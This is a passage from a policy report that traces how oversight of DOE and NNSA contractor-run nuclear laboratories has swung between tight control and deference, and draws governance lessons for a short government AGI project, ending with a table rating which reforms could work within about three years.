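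The commission wanted officials to decide what a program should achieve and the laboratories to decide how. A laboratory could build an ordinary office building or sign a research agreement with a company without asking for approval each time, but it would have to be open about its results. The commission also wanted to keep two laboratories for designing warheads. Galvin's task force had wanted to move much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere within five years, because it thought the need for a second opinion didn't justify a second laboratory.

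Cohon's group tried to stop the cycle of studies by proposing a permanent, independent body to follow up on reforms and advise Congress. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz supported most of the group's recommendations but preferred to use his own advisory board. Mies, who had just joined that board, vouched for its independence. Cohon thought the board could advise the Secretary well enough but could not give Congress the independent advice it needed.

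### Tracking the changes to 2020

Congress arranged one long follow-up by a joint panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the National Academy of Public Administration. From 2016 to 2020, the panel tracked how NNSA responded to Augustine and Mies. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) describes three older problems the panel was looking for: staff put their own specialty ahead of the mission, parts of the system distrusted one another, and people avoided risks instead of managing them.

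In December 2016, NNSA sent Congress a plan for fixing these problems. The plan listed actions without linking them to results and had no baselines for measuring improvement, so the panel had to rely largely on its own interviews and site visits.

By 2020, staff interviewed on both sides described a less hostile relationship, and the National Academies credited independent reviews with prompting redesigns that saved billions of dollars on two large construction projects. But the panel called the progress "fragile" and found that it was felt mostly in upper management. One of the two projects, a uranium plant at Y-12, has since gone billions of dollars over budget.

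The panel disagreed with Augustine and Mies and advised Congress not to restructure NNSA again. It preferred to give each Administrator a fixed term and let them stay until the Senate confirmed a successor. It also asked NNSA to find a better contract for its three laboratories, another sign that few reviewers supported the award-fee model.

### From the high-risk list to the 2025 changes

GAO keeps a list of federal programs that are especially vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. The department's contract management has been on it since 1990, and GAO confirmed in August 2026 that it was still there. GAO removed the Office of Science from the listing in January 2009 because the office had made progress. It later narrowed the listing for NNSA and the cleanup office to their contracts and to projects costing more than $750 million. Thirty-six years on the list is a poor record,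 but these changes show that parts of the department could improve without giving up contractor operation.

NNSA then tried to reform itself. *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a report by six NNSA officials, examined what was slowing the agency as its workload grew. According to Leone (2022), in *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*, the officials drew on about 250 interviews and made 18 recommendations. They wanted to drop award fees, which they thought had put company boards' desire for a good score in conflict with the agency's needs, though they conceded that the fees attracted more bidders. They also doubted that the parent companies contributed much.

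NNSA turned the advice into 15 reforms and by early 2025 counted 11 as implemented. Its 2024 contract for Pantex has a five-year base term and five-year options, much as the officials had proposed, but NNSA still pays award fees. GAO made eight recommendations about the program. Exchange Monitor's *GAO says NNSA not doing enough to improve how it monitors progress* reports that NNSA had not set up ways to collect data on whether the reforms worked.

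In March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered a further move toward deference. His memorandum lets officials delegate approval of construction projects costing up to $300 million and limits independent reviews of those costing between $300 million and $1 billion. The memorandum could affect 66 of the 80 projects under way at contractor-run sites, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). The 80 projects could cost $65.5 billion in total.

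The formal revision of the department's construction order was on hold in March 2026, but the Office of Science had already given laboratory directors the power to approve major steps in 20 projects at nine laboratories. That office is a reasonable place to begin, since it has the best record. The delegation is still unusual, because the directors work for the contractors running the projects.

GAO warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems. It found no evidence yet of harm or savings, and the agencies had set no goals for judging the change. The agencies planned to rely on yearly evaluations of individual contractors.

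The department has also had fewer people to notice problems, having lost more than 3,500 employees in 2025 (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025). In August 2026, it cut requirements from a set of its standing orders. Officials could defend either step, but the two together leave the department more dependent on what contractors report about their own work.

### Why control and deference alternate

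After a scandal, ordering a new check is the easiest way for officials to show that they have acted. Removing it later is risky, because whoever does so will be blamed if something goes wrong, while nobody is blamed for the hours it wastes. Checks therefore accumulate until a panel finds that they are seriously hindering the laboratories' work. Officials then cut back, sometimes because they also need to save money, and nobody notices the problems they now miss until the next failure.

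People who favor deference can point out that thousands of rules didn't produce security. Wen Ho Lee copied most of his files in 1993 and 1994, shortly before Galvin's task force counted the requirements. They can also argue that experts work badly when they need permission for everything. In *Turning the Page*, the Center for American Progress joined the conservative Heritage Foundation and a technology think tank in urging the department to let laboratory managers decide more and to rely on contractors' assurance systems and a yearly evaluation.

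The best evidence on the other side comes from Y-12, where federal staff deferred to highly rated contractors and left broken equipment in place. In a more recent example, cleanup contractors filed nuclear safety violations as "suggestions."

The two sides usually criticize different kinds of supervision. An official learns almost nothing about a laboratory's safety by approving a scientist's travel, but can test a camera without taking any decision away from the contractor. An agency could do much less of the first kind of checking and more of the second. It would need to know which checks were useful, but the National Academies found in 2017 that neither NNSA nor its contractors had defined or listed the "burdensome" practices they had argued about for years. NNSA did not survey them until 2019.

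Turnover makes the problem worse. By the time Rudman's panel reported, Energy Secretaries had served about two and a half years on average, and under secretaries less than 18 months. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats noted in 1999 that one administration had created an independent security office and the next had undone it.

### The Office of Science and Naval Reactors

The Office of Science uses the same kind of contract as NNSA and has had fewer scandals. The 2015 commission found that the office's laboratories generally had a much better relationship with the department than the other laboratories did. NNSA copied the office's yearly planning process.

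The missions of the Office of Science laboratories and the weapons laboratories differ too much for the contract to explain the difference in their results. Most Office of Science research is open, so there are fewer secrets to lose. Visiting scientists use the large machines and journal reviewers read the results, so officials get outside opinions without having to arrange them. The office has also had failures, including Brookhaven's tritium leak and Fermilab's cost overruns. An AGI project would do research, as the Office of Science laboratories do, but with the secrecy of Los Alamos.

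Naval Reactors, the program that designs power plants for submarines and aircraft carriers, is a closer comparison. It is part of NNSA and contractors run its laboratories, yet Augustine excluded it from his criticism and called its efforts "truly enormously successful." Its director normally serves eight years, and its federal engineers know enough to challenge the contractors on technical details. It has also worked on the same kind of machine since the 1950s, which makes expertise easier to build. Evidently, close federal control of contractor-run laboratories can work if the officials are experts.

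### Government-run laboratories

Federal employees manage the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has avoided disasters like those at the weapons sites. But the laboratory mostly studies fossil fuels and related technology and holds no warheads or plutonium, so its record is weak evidence about who should run a dangerous project.

Other federal laboratories are a better test. In June 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of the agency's employees to anthrax by sending its other laboratories bacteria that had not been properly killed. In February 2021, fuel overheated and was damaged in a research reactor that the National Institute of Standards and Technology runs in Maryland. The reactor stayed shut for about two years.

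Like the accidents at contractor-run sites, these involved poor procedures and staff who thought a step had worked when it hadn't. Responsibility was clearer, since one agency owned the laboratory and employed the staff. The reactor also had an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigated the accident and decided when the reactor could restart, whereas the Energy Department regulates most nuclear safety at its own sites. But government operation can also weaken accountability, because an agency can replace a contractor and keep the staff, but it can't replace itself. Augustine's experience suggests that individual officials are also hard to punish.

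### Reforms that a short project could use

Many of these reforms would take too long to help an AGI project. A three-year project that began when Augustine and Mies finished their report in late 2014 would have ended before the tracking panel published its second interim report. The classifications below are this report's own analysis and assume a project of about three years.

| Reform | Time it needs | Fit with a three-year AGI project |
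|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding trust between officials and contractors | Still fragile after five years at NNSA | Poor; the project should not depend on it |
| Contract extensions as the main reward | About five years before the first one | Poor; the work might be over by then |
| Expert federal staff, as at Naval Reactors | Years to train; months to hire or borrow | Possible if the agency recruits them before work starts |
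| A leader with a long, fixed term | Six to eight years in the nuclear examples | Partial; one person could serve for the whole project |
| A single line of authority | A law or order could create it at the start | Good |
| Independent reviewers | Months, if experts are available | Good, if the contractor can't delay their access |
| Baselines for judging supervision | Weeks or months | Good; hard to reconstruct later |

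A fast AGI project would also have little time to recover from a reorganization. NNSA spent its first months filling posts and arguing over who could give orders, and a contractor could train a new model in that time. Congress would do better to settle the chain of command before work begins, even imperfectly, than to fix it halfway through.

From the first day, the agency could measure its own supervision by recording the reason for each approval, how long it took and whether it changed the decision. After a few months, officials could drop the approvals that only caused delay. They would have to treat checks against rare disasters differently, because even a good one might never stop anything during the project. Officials could test those checks with planted faults before deciding whether to keep them.
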